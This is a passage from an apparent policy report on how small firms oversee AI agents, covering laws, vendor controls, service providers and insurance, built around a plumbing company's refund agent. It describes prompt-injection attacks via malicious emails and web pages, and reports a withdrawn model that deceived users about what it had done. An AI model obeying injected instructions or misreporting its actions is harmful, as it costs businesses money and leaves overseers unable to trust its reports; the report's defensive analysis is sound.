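Neither law requires a cap on refunds, a separate login for the agent or a barrier between the inbox and the payment account, so a firm could comply fully with either and still lose $1,900 in fraudulent refunds to a malicious email. Both laws mainly protect people from hidden or unfair decisions, and here the company itself would bear the loss.

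### The patchwork of state laws and the case against exemptions

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all sizes, wants a single national framework instead of comprehensive state AI laws. In the Chamber's 2025 survey, reported by Retail Dive, 65% of small-business owners worried about the compliance and litigation costs of differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 percentage points from a year earlier. Fewer than one in three felt well prepared for duties such as disclosing AI use or providing human oversight. Among small firms that used AI, 77% told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) that limits on the technology would hurt their growth, operations and profits.

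The survey shows that owners are worried, but it doesn't measure what the laws cost them. Few businesses would tell a pollster that limits on something they use would help them, and the Chamber has been campaigning on this issue. The patchwork of state laws was also smaller than the number of bills suggests. States had introduced 260 AI measures in 2025 by late June and passed 22, according to a count by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, cited by Retail Dive.

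The fixed-cost argument still applies, and a patchwork of state laws multiplies the cost. If advice on each additional state's law cost $2,000 a year, an online shop with 12 employees and customers in ten regulated states would pay $20,000 a year, or more than $1,600 per employee. The plumbing company works within driving distance of its office, so it needs to know the law of one state, or perhaps two. The patchwork would affect it mainly through its vendor, which sells in every state and might raise its price or withdraw a feature, as app developers did under the GDPR.

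An exemption for small firms would remove the cost, but it would also leave the people those firms deal with less protected. An applicant whom an AI rejects loses the job whatever the employer's size, and with an exemption might never learn that an AI was involved. Vendors could also have less reason to build functions for giving notice and offering a review if most of their customers didn't have to do either, and customers who wanted those functions anyway might not find them.

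These people would still have some protection, because ordinary law applies to a firm that uses AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about fares. A customer might have a similar claim if the plumbing company's agent had promised them a free repair. Even the Chamber's proposal would let state attorneys general keep enforcing general laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination. But people can use those laws only if they know something went wrong, and rejected applicants often don't.

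Whether small firms should be exempt seems to depend on the duty. An annual impact assessment costs a small firm a lot, and its owner may learn little from it, so there is a good case for an exemption. A notice costs almost nothing once the vendor supplies the wording, and the applicant can't easily get the information any other way. Colorado has ended up close to this position by dropping the expensive duties and keeping the cheap ones for all firms, regardless of size.

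### Safe harbours for firms that have never heard of the framework

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a firm from liability if it followed a named standard. This protection ought to give owners a reason to read an otherwise voluntary framework. Colorado's 2024 defence would have been a good test of this, but the state repealed it before any firm could use it.

It would probably not have helped small firms much. *The growing importance of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, by Baker McKenzie, advises a firm that wants to show it complied to go through every action in NIST's Playbook, record whether each is relevant and why, list how it deals with the relevant ones, plan how to fill the gaps, and repeat the exercise regularly. If there were 200 actions and each took 15 minutes, the exercise would take 50 hours. At $50 an hour, the defence would cost the plumbing company $2,500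 each time.

Whether that cost is worth paying depends on the risk of enforcement. If the likely penalty were $50,000 and the chance of facing it were one in 1,000 a year, the defence would be worth about $50 a year. The exercise would pay for itself only if the chance were at least one in 20. The defence is worth even less if the law gives firms time to fix violations, because a firm can wait for a warning before acting.

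Owners don't always calculate like this. The developers abandoned their apps over a fine they were very unlikely to face, so fear of a penalty might push some owners towards a safe harbour that isn't worth its cost. But they would have to know about the law first, and interest in the GDPR didn't peak until it took effect, even though it carried very large fines.

Texas still has a safe harbour for AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as intentional unlawful discrimination. A firm has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. It also has a defence, without following any framework, if it discovers the violation through testing or feedback from others. Like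 Colorado, Texas gives firms 60 days to fix a violation. A plumbing company that never meant to discriminate would have little to fear from the act, so it would have little reason to seek the safe harbour.

Another Texas law, on cybersecurity, suits small firms better. Since September 2025 it has protected businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a data breach if they had a security programme suitable for their size in place. Firms with 100 or more employees need to follow a full framework, and those with 20 to 99 can follow a basic set of controls. Those with fewer than 20 need simple measures such as password policies and staff training, so the plumbing company could qualify without reading any NIST documents.

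Small firms can be unaware of a reward even when it is easy to earn. Cyber Essentials comes with free insurance, yet most very small British firms haven't heard of it. A safe harbour is more likely to influence a firm that already has a lawyer or compliance officer looking for ways to reduce its liability, and such firms tend to be large.

It could also reward the wrong work. The Colorado defence would have encouraged the owner to spend 50 hours documenting the agent, even if nobody limited what it could pay out. A rule modelled on the Texas cybersecurity law could instead protect a firm that had put a few basic limits on its agent, such as a cap on payments. The owner could set those up with the IT firm in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to tell the owner about the rule.

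## Controls that come built into agent products

Limits that the vendor turns on by default protect even owners who have never heard of NIST or read an AI law. The best-known agents launched in 2026 come with several. Most of these limits stop an agent from spending its user's money without permission, but they do much less to stop it from giving away a company's money in small, plausible refunds, as the plumbing company's agent could.

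### What four products do by default

Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later. Both are personal agents that keep working after the user closes the app, and small firms can use them too. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* lists Business plans among those that offer Dots, and Constantin reports that Meta has a version of Muse for small businesses that links to the online-shop software Shopify.

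Two other products, HubSpot's Breeze and OpenAI's workspace agents, are for building agents that a whole company shares. Staff can use OpenAI's workspace agents in ChatGPT or Slack. The table draws on OpenAI's description of Dots and its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), Staufer and colleagues' findings on Breeze, and two articles on Muse, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) and The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe-powered checkout*. The row on Muse describes the personal version, and the small-business version may differ.

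| Product | What it can reach | What needs a person's approval | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | Apps the user connects | Whatever the user hasn't let it do alone | Pause it |
| Muse | Apps the user chooses, with separate permission to read and to make changes | More sensitive actions | Revoke its permissions |
| Breeze | Mainly the company's own databases and tools | Every action, unless the builder changes the setting | No documented stop control at the end of 2025 |
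| Workspace agents | Apps the administrator has enabled | Every action that changes something, unless the builder changes the setting | Unpublish or delete the agent |

Meta's agent Muse runs on its own machine in the cloud, alongside a separate program called Sentinel. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user for approval. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel lets it through, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. A malicious email that fooled Muse would still have to get past Sentinel. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts, along with Custom Rules that users set.

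Both companies are strictest about purchases. Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet made by the payments company Stripe. Stripe says the user approves the total of each purchase in the chat, and at many shops Link then issues a single-use virtual card for that purchase. Muse never has access to the real card details. OpenAI's equivalent, ChatGPT Wallet, is open to eligible American Plus and Pro subscribers. The user checks the item, the total and the card, then confirms with a face scan or fingerprint, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026).

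With this arrangement, an attacker who took control of the agent would find no card number to steal and couldn't buy anything without the user's face or thumbprint. But the plumbing company's agent issues refunds rather than making purchases. A wallet doesn't protect against misuse of those refunds, because the agent sends them through the company's own payment account and needs no card once somebody has authorized it to issue them.

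The general permission settings for connected apps are more relevant. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT needs approval even to read.
- **Allow read actions:** it can read freely but needs approval to change anything.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** it also makes minor changes alone, while riskier ones may need confirmation or may not go through at all.
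- **Allow all actions:** it does everything the app supports without approval.

The third level applies unless another policy overrides it. OpenAI's examples of riskier actions include sending an email, deleting a record and making a financial transaction, so a refund would probably wait for a person. The fourth level isn't in the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for a single app. Owners could also misread these settings, because changing a permission doesn't disconnect the app. To cut the agent off from the payment account, an owner has to disconnect the account itself.

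A small vendor can be stricter than either giant about what an agent does. Protocol sells software to coaches, who can connect an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to it. According to Protocol's *Approvals & safety*, nothing leaves the software until the coach approves it, and the company deliberately left out any way to approve everything at once. However, the assistant can read whatever the coach can, including clients' messages and billing, and anything it reads also goes to the company that runs the model.

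### Better controls for bigger customers

Small firms often get fewer controls than large ones, even from the same vendor. On OpenAI's Business plan, an administrator can switch an app on or off for the whole company. On the Enterprise and Edu (university and school) plans, the administrator can also choose which employees may use it. OpenAI's *Feature controls and integrations with your tools* (2025) also describes the Business workspace as more limited.

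The gap is wider for logs. For Enterprise and Edu customers, OpenAI records every workspace agent run and configuration change. Nobody can edit these records afterwards, and 99% of entries appear within half an hour. A security team can feed them into its monitoring software to look for unusual activity. The plumbing company has no such team, and twenty refunds could go through in less than half an hour. The office manager would still learn more about what had happened from the log than from a bank statement.

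Dots users get a simpler tool, a screen that lists what the agent is doing, what it has finished and what it is watching for in the background. The plumbing company's owner would find that easier to read than a log file. But the screen helps only if somebody looks at it, while monitoring software can send an alert.

Some default settings also differ. According to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*, tasks triggered by an event are off by default in Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces until an administrator enables them for particular roles. These tasks call for caution because the event could be an email from a stranger. Other defaults widen use. Since 18 November, Dots have been available to eligible Enterprise customers unless an administrator opts out.

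Meta divides its products in a similar way. Its Business Agent answers customers on WhatsApp and Messenger, and a business can set one up within minutes. More than a million businesses use one, according to WhatsApp Business' *Introducing Meta Business Agent*. Shopifreaks' *Meta launches AI business agents to book appointments and close sales* describes a separate platform for building custom agents, where enterprise customers get deeper controls, guardrails and ways to measure results.

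Vendors have reasonable grounds for offering more controls to large customers. A company with 5,000 employees needs to control who can use what, while a twelve-person plumbing company can agree on that in conversation. Large customers also pay more and have security teams that refuse to buy products without logs. But small companies also need some of the controls they lack. An alert after the third refund of the day would help the plumbing company more than it would help a firm with a fraud department.

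### What the vendors' guides ask of customers

OpenAI wrote its overview of workspace agents for security, legal, compliance, IT and business staff at its Enterprise and Edu customers. It recommends that administrators check group membership, assign roles, enable only approved apps and confirm which actions can change data. Before widely deploying an agent that can change other systems, customers should also decide how to review its work, who approves it, how to undo it and what to do after an incident. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, also for Enterprise customers, runs to about 50 pages and includes a checklist.

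The plumbing company's owner could use some of this by finding out which of the agent's actions change data and writing down how to reverse a refund, if that is possible. But the owner would first have to recognise that a document about "workspace governance" applies to a tool that issues $80 refunds.

OpenAI's advice to individual users is shorter and more practical. In *ChatGPT agent*, the company tells them to enable only the apps a task needs, review permissions regularly and stop the agent if anything looks suspicious. It also warns against open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything." The plumbing company's standing instructions are similar, since its agent reads the inbox and then chooses whether to book, invoice or refund. An owner who followed this advice alone would have separated those jobs.

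OpenAI's overview includes no figures on how many customers follow its steps. The closest thing to a measurement is an Anthropic study, which found that users increasingly turned off step-by-step approval in Claude Code as they gained experience. That study covered one control in one product. A vendor could do a similar analysis of small firms. It already holds its customers' settings, so it would not need a survey to count how many have changed the default approval rule.

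Google and Microsoft also publish a good deal about safety. Staufer and colleagues found that these two companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, had the most consistent and extensive reporting. Much of what the researchers recorded concerns how a company tests and governs its own technology. For example, Google has published a system card, a report on a system's risks and safety tests, for an agent that operates a computer. This information could help an expert choose between products, but it wouldn't help an office manager decide which settings to turn off in Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

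### What the vendor watches, and who pays for a mistake

Vendors have access to millions of accounts, but the monitoring they describe is mostly for catching customers who misuse the AI. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that trained staff review flagged accounts and conversations to judge whether somebody has broken its policies or may be planning violence. That review isn't meant to catch business mistakes, such as a plumbing company refunding the wrong customer.

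Detection is also harder when a system examines each request separately, because each $95 refund in a series looks normal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that OpenAI is working on a system that looks for patterns across related requests, while its existing safeguards assess them one at a time. This is the right approach for twenty small refunds, but OpenAI designed the system to detect misuse of its models by business customers with strict privacy terms. The customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity unless the customer shares more, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, so the customer still needs someone to read the alert.

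Better monitoring also reduces privacy. To recognise a wrong refund, the vendor would need to read the complaint, look at the job record and know the company's refund policy. Many owners wouldn't want an AI company to read their customers' complaints, and some of those customers would object more strongly.

The business that deploys an agent tends to be responsible for its behaviour. Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed Breeze agent as a joint product of HubSpot and its customer, but conclude that the customer becomes responsible for the particular agent's guardrails. The tribunal in the Air Canada case reached a similar conclusion about the airline's chatbot.

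A person who buys something through ChatGPT Wallet keeps the right to dispute the charge with the card company, but a business that sends a refund to a thief generally has no such right, because it authorised the payment itself. The plumbing company would have to recover the $1,900 from the thief or from whoever set up the agent, and a contract with the vendor or the IT firm may limit what it can claim.

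### What the AI Agent Index found about safety information

Buyers have little public information for comparing the safety of agent products. The AI Agent Index looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents, 240 items in all, and found nothing public for 135 of them.

Safety information was missing most often for business agents. For the 13 workflow platforms in the Index, which include Breeze, Zapier and Copilot Studio, 66% of it was missing, compared with 44% for agents in chat apps. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight points, while Manus, a general-purpose agent, had information on one.

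| Control or test | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop | 20 |
| Documented isolation from other systems | 9 |
| Documented defence against malicious instructions, among consumer agents | 7 |
| Documented testing by an outside party | 3 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |

Stop controls are less useful than the first row suggests. On some business platforms, a business can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use. If one agent both answers the phone and pays refunds, the owner can't stop the refunds without also losing night-time call answering. The plumbing company avoids this problem because its IT firm built the refund workflow separately and can disconnect it while the answering service keeps running.

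The published tests also cover different risks from the ones a small firm faces. AI developers concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, and on whether a model behaves as intended, while business platforms concentrate on data security and compliance. HubSpot, for example, had an outside company try to break into Breeze but published neither the method nor the results. An owner will rarely learn from either group's documents how often an agent pays an undeserved refund.

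Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies had made public by the end of 2025 and didn't test any of the products, so a missing entry may mean only that the company didn't disclose a safeguard that works. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the record, and the developers of just four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments. The Index also predates Dots and Muse. But the first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information on what agents could do and little on safety.

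### Where safeguards are weak or missing

Some products have fewer safeguards. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, works without further approval once the user gives it a task. In 2025, security researchers showed that text on a malicious web page could act as a command to Comet, and that specially written web addresses could extract data from connected services. Eight of the 30 agents in the Index, including Copilot Studio and Google's Gemini Enterprise, had known security incidents or reported concerns. This is probably partly because researchers examine famous products most closely.

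In other cases the person who builds the agent removes the safeguard. Staufer and colleagues found that Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally supply guardrails as optional modules. At the plumbing company, the IT firm decided which safeguards to use when it set up refunds of up to $100. Someone may have turned off an approval step that was on at first, because the agent was meant to save the office manager's time.

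Running the agent software on the firm's own computer can remove more of the built-in controls. Muse works on a separate machine in the cloud and can use stored passwords but not read them. An agent on the office computer may be able to open any file and use any account that its owner can. There is no second check on its actions unless the owner installs one. The owner may also make the agent's control page reachable from the internet, perhaps to use it from a phone. If the owner doesn't protect the page properly, a stranger who finds it can give the agent orders.

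OpenClaw is agent software of this kind. According to Axios, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, wrote that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac. One case can't show how often this happens, but it happened to someone who knows far more about AI than most owners of small firms do.

Few figures exist on how many small firms have had an incident involving an AI agent. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 65% of 418 IT and security professionals reported at least one in the past year. A company that sells security for agents paid for the survey, according to Dynamic Business. The survey also leaves out firms like a twelve-person plumbing company, which has no IT or security professional. Such a firm's incident rate could be lower because its agent does less, or higher because nobody checks what the agent does.

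### The case for relying on vendors

The vendor can build protections that no small firm could. Suppose an email contains hidden instructions for an agent to open a web address that includes a customer's phone number. Opening the page would send the number to whoever runs the site. To prevent this, OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, which it collects without access to anyone's conversations. Before an agent automatically opens an address, the system checks whether it is in the index. An address containing a private phone number almost certainly won't be, so the agent has to try another site or the user gets a warning. The owner of the plumbing company doesn't need to know the index exists for this check to work.

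Vendors that train their own models can also withdraw a bad one. In September, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). If the model had reached the office manager, an agent built on it might have told her that it had refused a refund when it had paid it. She could have found out only by comparing the agent's reports with the payment account.

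Microsoft's experience with login security suggests that a vendor's default settings also reach firms that no guide reaches, including those whose owners never open an email about AI.

### The case against

The vendor doesn't know which refunds are correct at a particular firm. A customer who complains about a leaking joint may deserve the full $80 back, a free second visit or nothing, depending on what the plumber found under the sink. OpenAI can detect that an action is a payment, but not that the customer has already had a cash refund for the same job.

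The vendor's interests also differ from the customer's. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, so Meta would earn nothing from a purchase that a cautious user abandons. Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, told Reuters that the company wants its business agent to complete payments, process bookings and place orders. OpenAI charges for workspace agents by use, so it earns more when they run more often. According to its April overview, administrators could limit spending across the workspace but could not set a separate budget cap for an individual agent. Small firms have noticed this kind of cost, and Constantin reports that nearly half of the AI buyers in Pax8's survey received a bigger bill than they expected.

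Vendors also have an incentive to build in controls. Customers would soon leave a vendor whose agents regularly lost them money, and approving a purchase is much less trouble than disputing one. That may be why Meta and OpenAI are so careful about purchases. Vendors face less pressure to prevent undeserved refunds, because the firm using the agent may never notice them and, if it does, will probably blame its own settings.

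Users may also approve requests out of habit. Techlicious reports that Anthropic found Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, which Anthropic described as approval fatigue. Meta's executives told Axios they had the same worry, which is why Muse doesn't require approval for every small action. The 93% rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because if 93% of the requests were harmless, a user who read every word would also approve 93% of them. The overall rate doesn't show how many of the harmful requests people approved, which is what matters.

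The danger also depends on how many approval requests arrive. A programmer may get dozens in an afternoon. Suppose the plumbing company's agent handles 40 conversations a week and takes two actions in each. If every action needed approval, the office manager would get about 350 requests a month. If six of those were refunds, she might well approve them along with the bookings. If only refunds needed approval, she would spend 12 minutes a month on the six requests, at two minutes each, and twenty in one evening would stand out.

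Even a perfectly attentive user couldn't make up for an unreliable agent. On ShellBench, a test drawn from more than ten million real interactions, the most advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of the time, according to 凤凰网. Most such failures probably only waste time, but a person who has to correct every third task may still doubt that the agent was worth buying.

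### The plumbing company's refund limit

The company's existing limit of $100 per refund would not stop the twenty fraudulent requests, because each is for $95. Many product controls work in the same way. In OpenAI's workspace agents, for example, a builder can restrict the values an agent may put into a request, presumably including the amount of a refund, but a $100 limit there would also let all twenty requests through. A product from the verification company Sumsub requires proof that an authorised person is present when an agent tries to approve an invoice above a set amount, but a thief who knows or guesses the amount can stay below it.

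The next table compares four controls. In the first attack, all twenty requests arrive within an hour and ask for the money on a new card. In the second, the thief sends one request a week. The last column covers a mistake in which the agent refunds $80 to a real customer who wasn't owed it.

| Control | Loss if all twenty arrive in an hour | Loss at one a week | Honest $80 mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
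| Limit of $100 per refund | $1,900 | $1,900 | Paid |
| Limit of $200 per day | $190 | $1,900 | Paid |
| Refunds only to the card that paid for the job | $0 | $0 | Paid |
| Office manager checks every refund against the job record | $0 | $0 | Probably caught |

The daily limit works well against a thief who tries to take a lot at once, but it doesn't stop one who spreads the theft over many days. The rule that refunds go only to the original card stops both, and a payment service could apply it to every business it serves without knowing their customers, prices or refund policies. The rule would also hold if a malicious email took complete control of the agent, because the payment service enforces it and the agent can't change it. A determined thief could still book a cheap job and then claim a refund on the card that paid for it, but capping refunds at the original payment would limit the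 profit.

Only the office manager's check can catch the honest mistake, because only someone at the company can find out what the plumber promised. The vendor can help by showing her the job, the payment and the customer's complaint on the same screen as the approval button. If she has to open three programs to review a $40 refund, she will soon stop checking refunds.

A sensible default would therefore combine the original-card rule, a low daily limit and approval for every refund, and let the company relax the last two. Some owners will relax them too far, or have the IT firm do it. Starting with a low limit is still safer, because the owner will notice if it is too low the first time it blocks a genuine refund, and can raise it that day, whereas a limit that is too high causes no trouble until the money has gone.

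## Service providers, insurers and large customers as sources of oversight

A payment service can enforce the original-card rule even if no one at the plumbing company understands it, but setting the daily limit or deciding which refunds need approval takes someone who knows both the agent and the business. The company already deals with an IT firm, a liability insurer and perhaps a large customer that checks its suppliers. Any of them might help with these decisions, and could bring a framework's practices into the company without the owner reading the framework.

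### How many firms use a managed service provider

Managed service providers (MSPs) reach more businesses than insurers or large customers do. DSIT found that 48% of British businesses had an external cybersecurity provider in late 2025. The share was 44% among firms with fewer than ten employees and 70% among those with 50 to 249. When asked where they had looked for security advice, 27% of businesses named an outside consultant or provider, and 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre.

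The MSPs would also be easier to reach than their clients because there are far fewer of them. CyberSmart (2026) cites a government count of 12,867 active MSPs in the UK. DSIT's figures imply that about 680,000 businesses have an outside security provider, so if all those providers were MSPs, each would serve about 53 businesses on average. If 3,000 MSPs followed a guide to AI agents, it could affect some 160,000 firms.

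A managed service provider that handles a firm's security doesn't necessarily look after its AI. GTIA, a trade association for IT service companies, surveyed 520 decision-makers at small and medium-sized firms in the United States and elsewhere. Half already worked with an IT provider or other partner on AI (Mitchell, 2026, *SMBs take cautious approach to AI adoption, study finds*). They most wanted help with training staff and choosing tools (38% each), while 28% wanted help with AI governance policies. Half of the sample used AI for operations and some customer-facing work, so these firms were probably keener on AI than most.

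### What MSPs offer and how ready they are

Kaseya, which makes software for managed service providers (MSPs), surveyed more than 1,000 of them for its *2026 State of the MSP report* (2026), according to MSP Channel's *2026 insights* (2026). Of these, 72% offered security services, 42% offered help with regulatory compliance, and 38% offered AI and automation. None of Kaseya's categories is specifically for AI policies or managing agents, so the 38% could include an MSP that connects an agent to a payment account without considering a cap on refunds.

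AI is also not yet a major source of revenue for most of the MSPs. Only 13% named AI and automation among their top three sources, although 48% expected them to be among their clients' top needs in 2026.

In a 2025 survey by OpenText, a security software company, about half of managed service providers (MSPs) felt ready to guide small firms in using AI tools, down from 90% a year earlier. CRN's *OpenText Survey* puts the share that felt fully prepared at 46%. Confidence probably fell because the tools had become harder to manage, or because MSPs had tried them and found out how much they still had to learn. OpenText (2025) singles out autonomous agents as an area where MSPs lacked confidence.

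Channel Dive reports that in another survey, of 333 MSPs, 94% were committed to automating AI readiness and compliance services, but only 43% had the maturity to deliver them at scale. One difficulty is that clients' systems differ. An MSP executive quoted in Channel Insider's *Survey* said the company could build automations for every client, "but we'd have to do it 700 times". At three hours per client, that would take 2,100 hours, or more than a year of one person's work.

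Most of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Kaseya and OpenText sell to or through MSPs, and so does AvePoint, which ran the survey of 333 MSPs with the research firm Omdia. High demand and low readiness give MSPs a good reason to buy these companies' products, and an OpenText vice-president told CRN that the readiness figure "signals opportunity". But MSPs have reputations to protect and might overstate how prepared they are, so the low readiness figures are more believable than the forecasts of demand.

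### How long it takes to stop an agent

Organisations with their own specialists often don't know how quickly they could stop an AI system. In 2026, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. It found that 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system because of a security incident (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). In an earlier release from the same poll, 32% thought they could do it within an hour and 7% thought it would take longer (ISACA, 2026).

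Respondents who don't know how long it would take to stop an AI system may still have colleagues who can stop it. An auditor, for example, may not know which switch to use when someone in operations does. But ISACA also found that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it tested regularly, and 20% didn't know who would be responsible if the AI caused harm. ISACA sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits from publicising such gaps. Its respondents are also far more specialised in this area than the staff of a small business such as a plumbing company.

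The delay directly costs the business money when an agent can send payments. Suppose the plumbing company's agent pays one fraudulent $95 refund every three minutes. The office manager notices after the third, when the company has lost $285, and calls the IT firm, which takes half an hour to disconnect the payment account. The agent pays ten more refunds in that time, bringing the loss to $1,235. If she could disconnect the account herself within three minutes, the company would lose at most $380.

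A small firm can disconnect an agent more easily because it may have only one agent and one connection to cut, but it has difficulty finding someone to do it at nine on a Saturday night. Some small organisations told the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that round-the-clock cover was a major benefit of using a managed service provider (MSP). If the plumbing company's contract covers only office hours, the IT firm won't disconnect the account until Monday.

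SC Media's *AI adoption outpaces governance, creating risks for businesses* (2026), which summarises an article on the Australian trade site ARN, links the ISACA poll to MSPs, reporting that weak governance is leaving them to manage their clients' AI risks, often without clear frameworks. The published poll results cover only respondents' own organisations, so they can't show how common this is, but the low readiness in the MSP surveys makes the claim plausible.

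### Responsibility without a contract for it

A managed service provider (MSP) can see and often change what a client's AI agent has access to, but it usually can't tell whether a customer deserved a refund. The MSP can recommend and set up a limit on the agent, but the client can refuse the limit or ask the MSP to remove it because it gets in the way.

The MSP has a reason to prevent embarrassing failures because it wants to keep the client. Business of Tech (2026), a news service for IT providers, argues that when something goes wrong, clients don't distinguish between the software vendor, the AI feature and the MSP, and they ask the provider they trust to explain it. The MSP may then have to answer for a workflow that it didn't design and never charged for overseeing.

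Charging for that oversight is hard when clients pay so little. In Kaseya's survey, 30% of MSPs, the largest group, earned an average of $1,000 or less a month from each client. If the plumbing company paid its IT firm $800 a month and the firm charged $150 an hour, reviewing the agent for two hours a month would raise the bill by more than a third. The owner might reasonably prefer to pay for one afternoon of setting limits on the agent, plus an alert when it reaches them.

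The plumbing company's IT firm would also be checking its own work. Recommending a safer design for the refund connection could mean admitting that its original design was careless.

Managed service providers don't oversee firms that don't hire them, which include more than half of British businesses with fewer than ten employees. Providers can also miss AI agents that their own clients use. If an owner turns on an AI receptionist in scheduling software, the provider may not find out until something breaks.

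### How an insurer could influence a small firm

An insurer can affect a firm's behaviour before anything goes wrong. When a firm applies for cover, it answers questions about its business and safeguards. The insurer then decides whether to offer a policy, what to charge and which losses to exclude. The insurer may refuse a claim or cancel the policy if an answer is materially false, so the firm has more reason to be truthful than it would in an anonymous survey.

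At-Bay's insurance applications are long for a small firm. Its *Cyber Short Insurance Application* (2026) has 11 pages and asks for the applicant's industry, revenue and number of employees before it covers security controls. The 15-page *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026) asks what personal records the firm holds, whether it encrypts its data, and whether it has written policies or governance frameworks for sensitive data. An owner could answer "yes" to the last question by relying on a one-page policy that nobody follows.

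British insurers have no consistent set of questions about how a client uses AI, a broker told Insurance Business in *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*. Brokers mostly have to volunteer whatever they think matters. The plumbing company's owner might not think to mention that the agent can send money, so the broker might not know to tell the insurer.

Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, told IT Brew (2025) that insurers would probably want firms to put guardrails on agents while they run. In her example, which is close to the plumbing company's situation, an agent handling a billing inbox receives a supplier's message and accidentally sends internal data back. Noma sells security for agents, so it would gain if insurers required these guardrails.

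### AI exclusions

Many existing policies may cover AI simply because the insurer never considered or excluded it. Insurers have started to exclude it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They are labelled ISO after Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which is unrelated to the standards body that publishes ISO/IEC 42001.

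The exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which covers a business when it injures someone, damages their property or causes harms such as defamation. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three exclusions. The broadest removes coverage for all of these harms when they arise from generative AI. Another removes coverage only for defamation and similar harms, and the third is for policies on products and completed work. Verisk defines generative AI as a model trained on data that can create content or responses, so a phone agent built on a language model would almost certainly count.

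W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion that removes cover for any actual or alleged use of AI. It is meant for policies that cover directors' decisions, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that the exclusion extends to a policyholder's failure to spot AI content produced by someone else.

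Nobody seems to know how many small firms have these exclusions. The co-founder of Testudo, a company selling AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's wording immediately. In July 2026, Insurance Journal reported that more insurers were asking regulators for permission to use the wording, but a Verisk executive who helped write it didn't know how many. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might hold back, because a policy that excludes AI is less attractive when every business uses AI.

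An owner may not notice the change. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow AI cover at renewal through revised definitions and endorsements, rather than a single obvious exclusion. Suppose the plumbing company's agent tells a caller with a burst pipe to turn the wrong valve, and the kitchen floods. The company might assume that its liability policy will pay, as it would if a plumber had given the same advice, and discover otherwise only when it makes a claim.

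Exclusions can also weaken oversight, because an insurer has much less reason to ask what the agent tells callers if it won't have to pay for the flooded kitchen.

### New cover for AI and agents

Several companies now sell the cover that other insurers are removing. The table draws on the announcement by HSB (part of the reinsurer Munich Re), Big “I”'s account of Testudo, material from Armilla, and a Fortune (2025) report on a start-up called AIUC.

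| Seller | What the policy can cover | Intended customers | Check on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSB | Injury, property damage, defamation and similar claims | Small and medium-sized firms, through other insurers | None mentioned at launch |
| Testudo | The same harms, plus other people's financial losses and leaked data | Firms using a vendor's AI, such as a customer-service chatbot | No invasive audit |
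| Armilla | Includes property damage caused by agents, and the cost of regulatory investigations | AI companies and mid-sized to very large businesses | Independent certification of the system with each policy |
| AIUC | Harm caused by agents | Vendors and their customers | Auditors try to make the agent fail, leak data or act dangerously |

HSB's policy seems the best suited to a plumbing company, but it also appears to involve the least checking. HSB introduced it in March 2026 as an addition to other insurers' business policies, subject to regulators' approval. One of HSB's examples is very close to the flooded kitchen: an appliance shop's chatbot writes faulty instructions for installing a dishwasher, causing a leak. The plumbing company's owner could get this cover without anyone examining the agent, which is convenient but doesn't reduce the chance of another flood.

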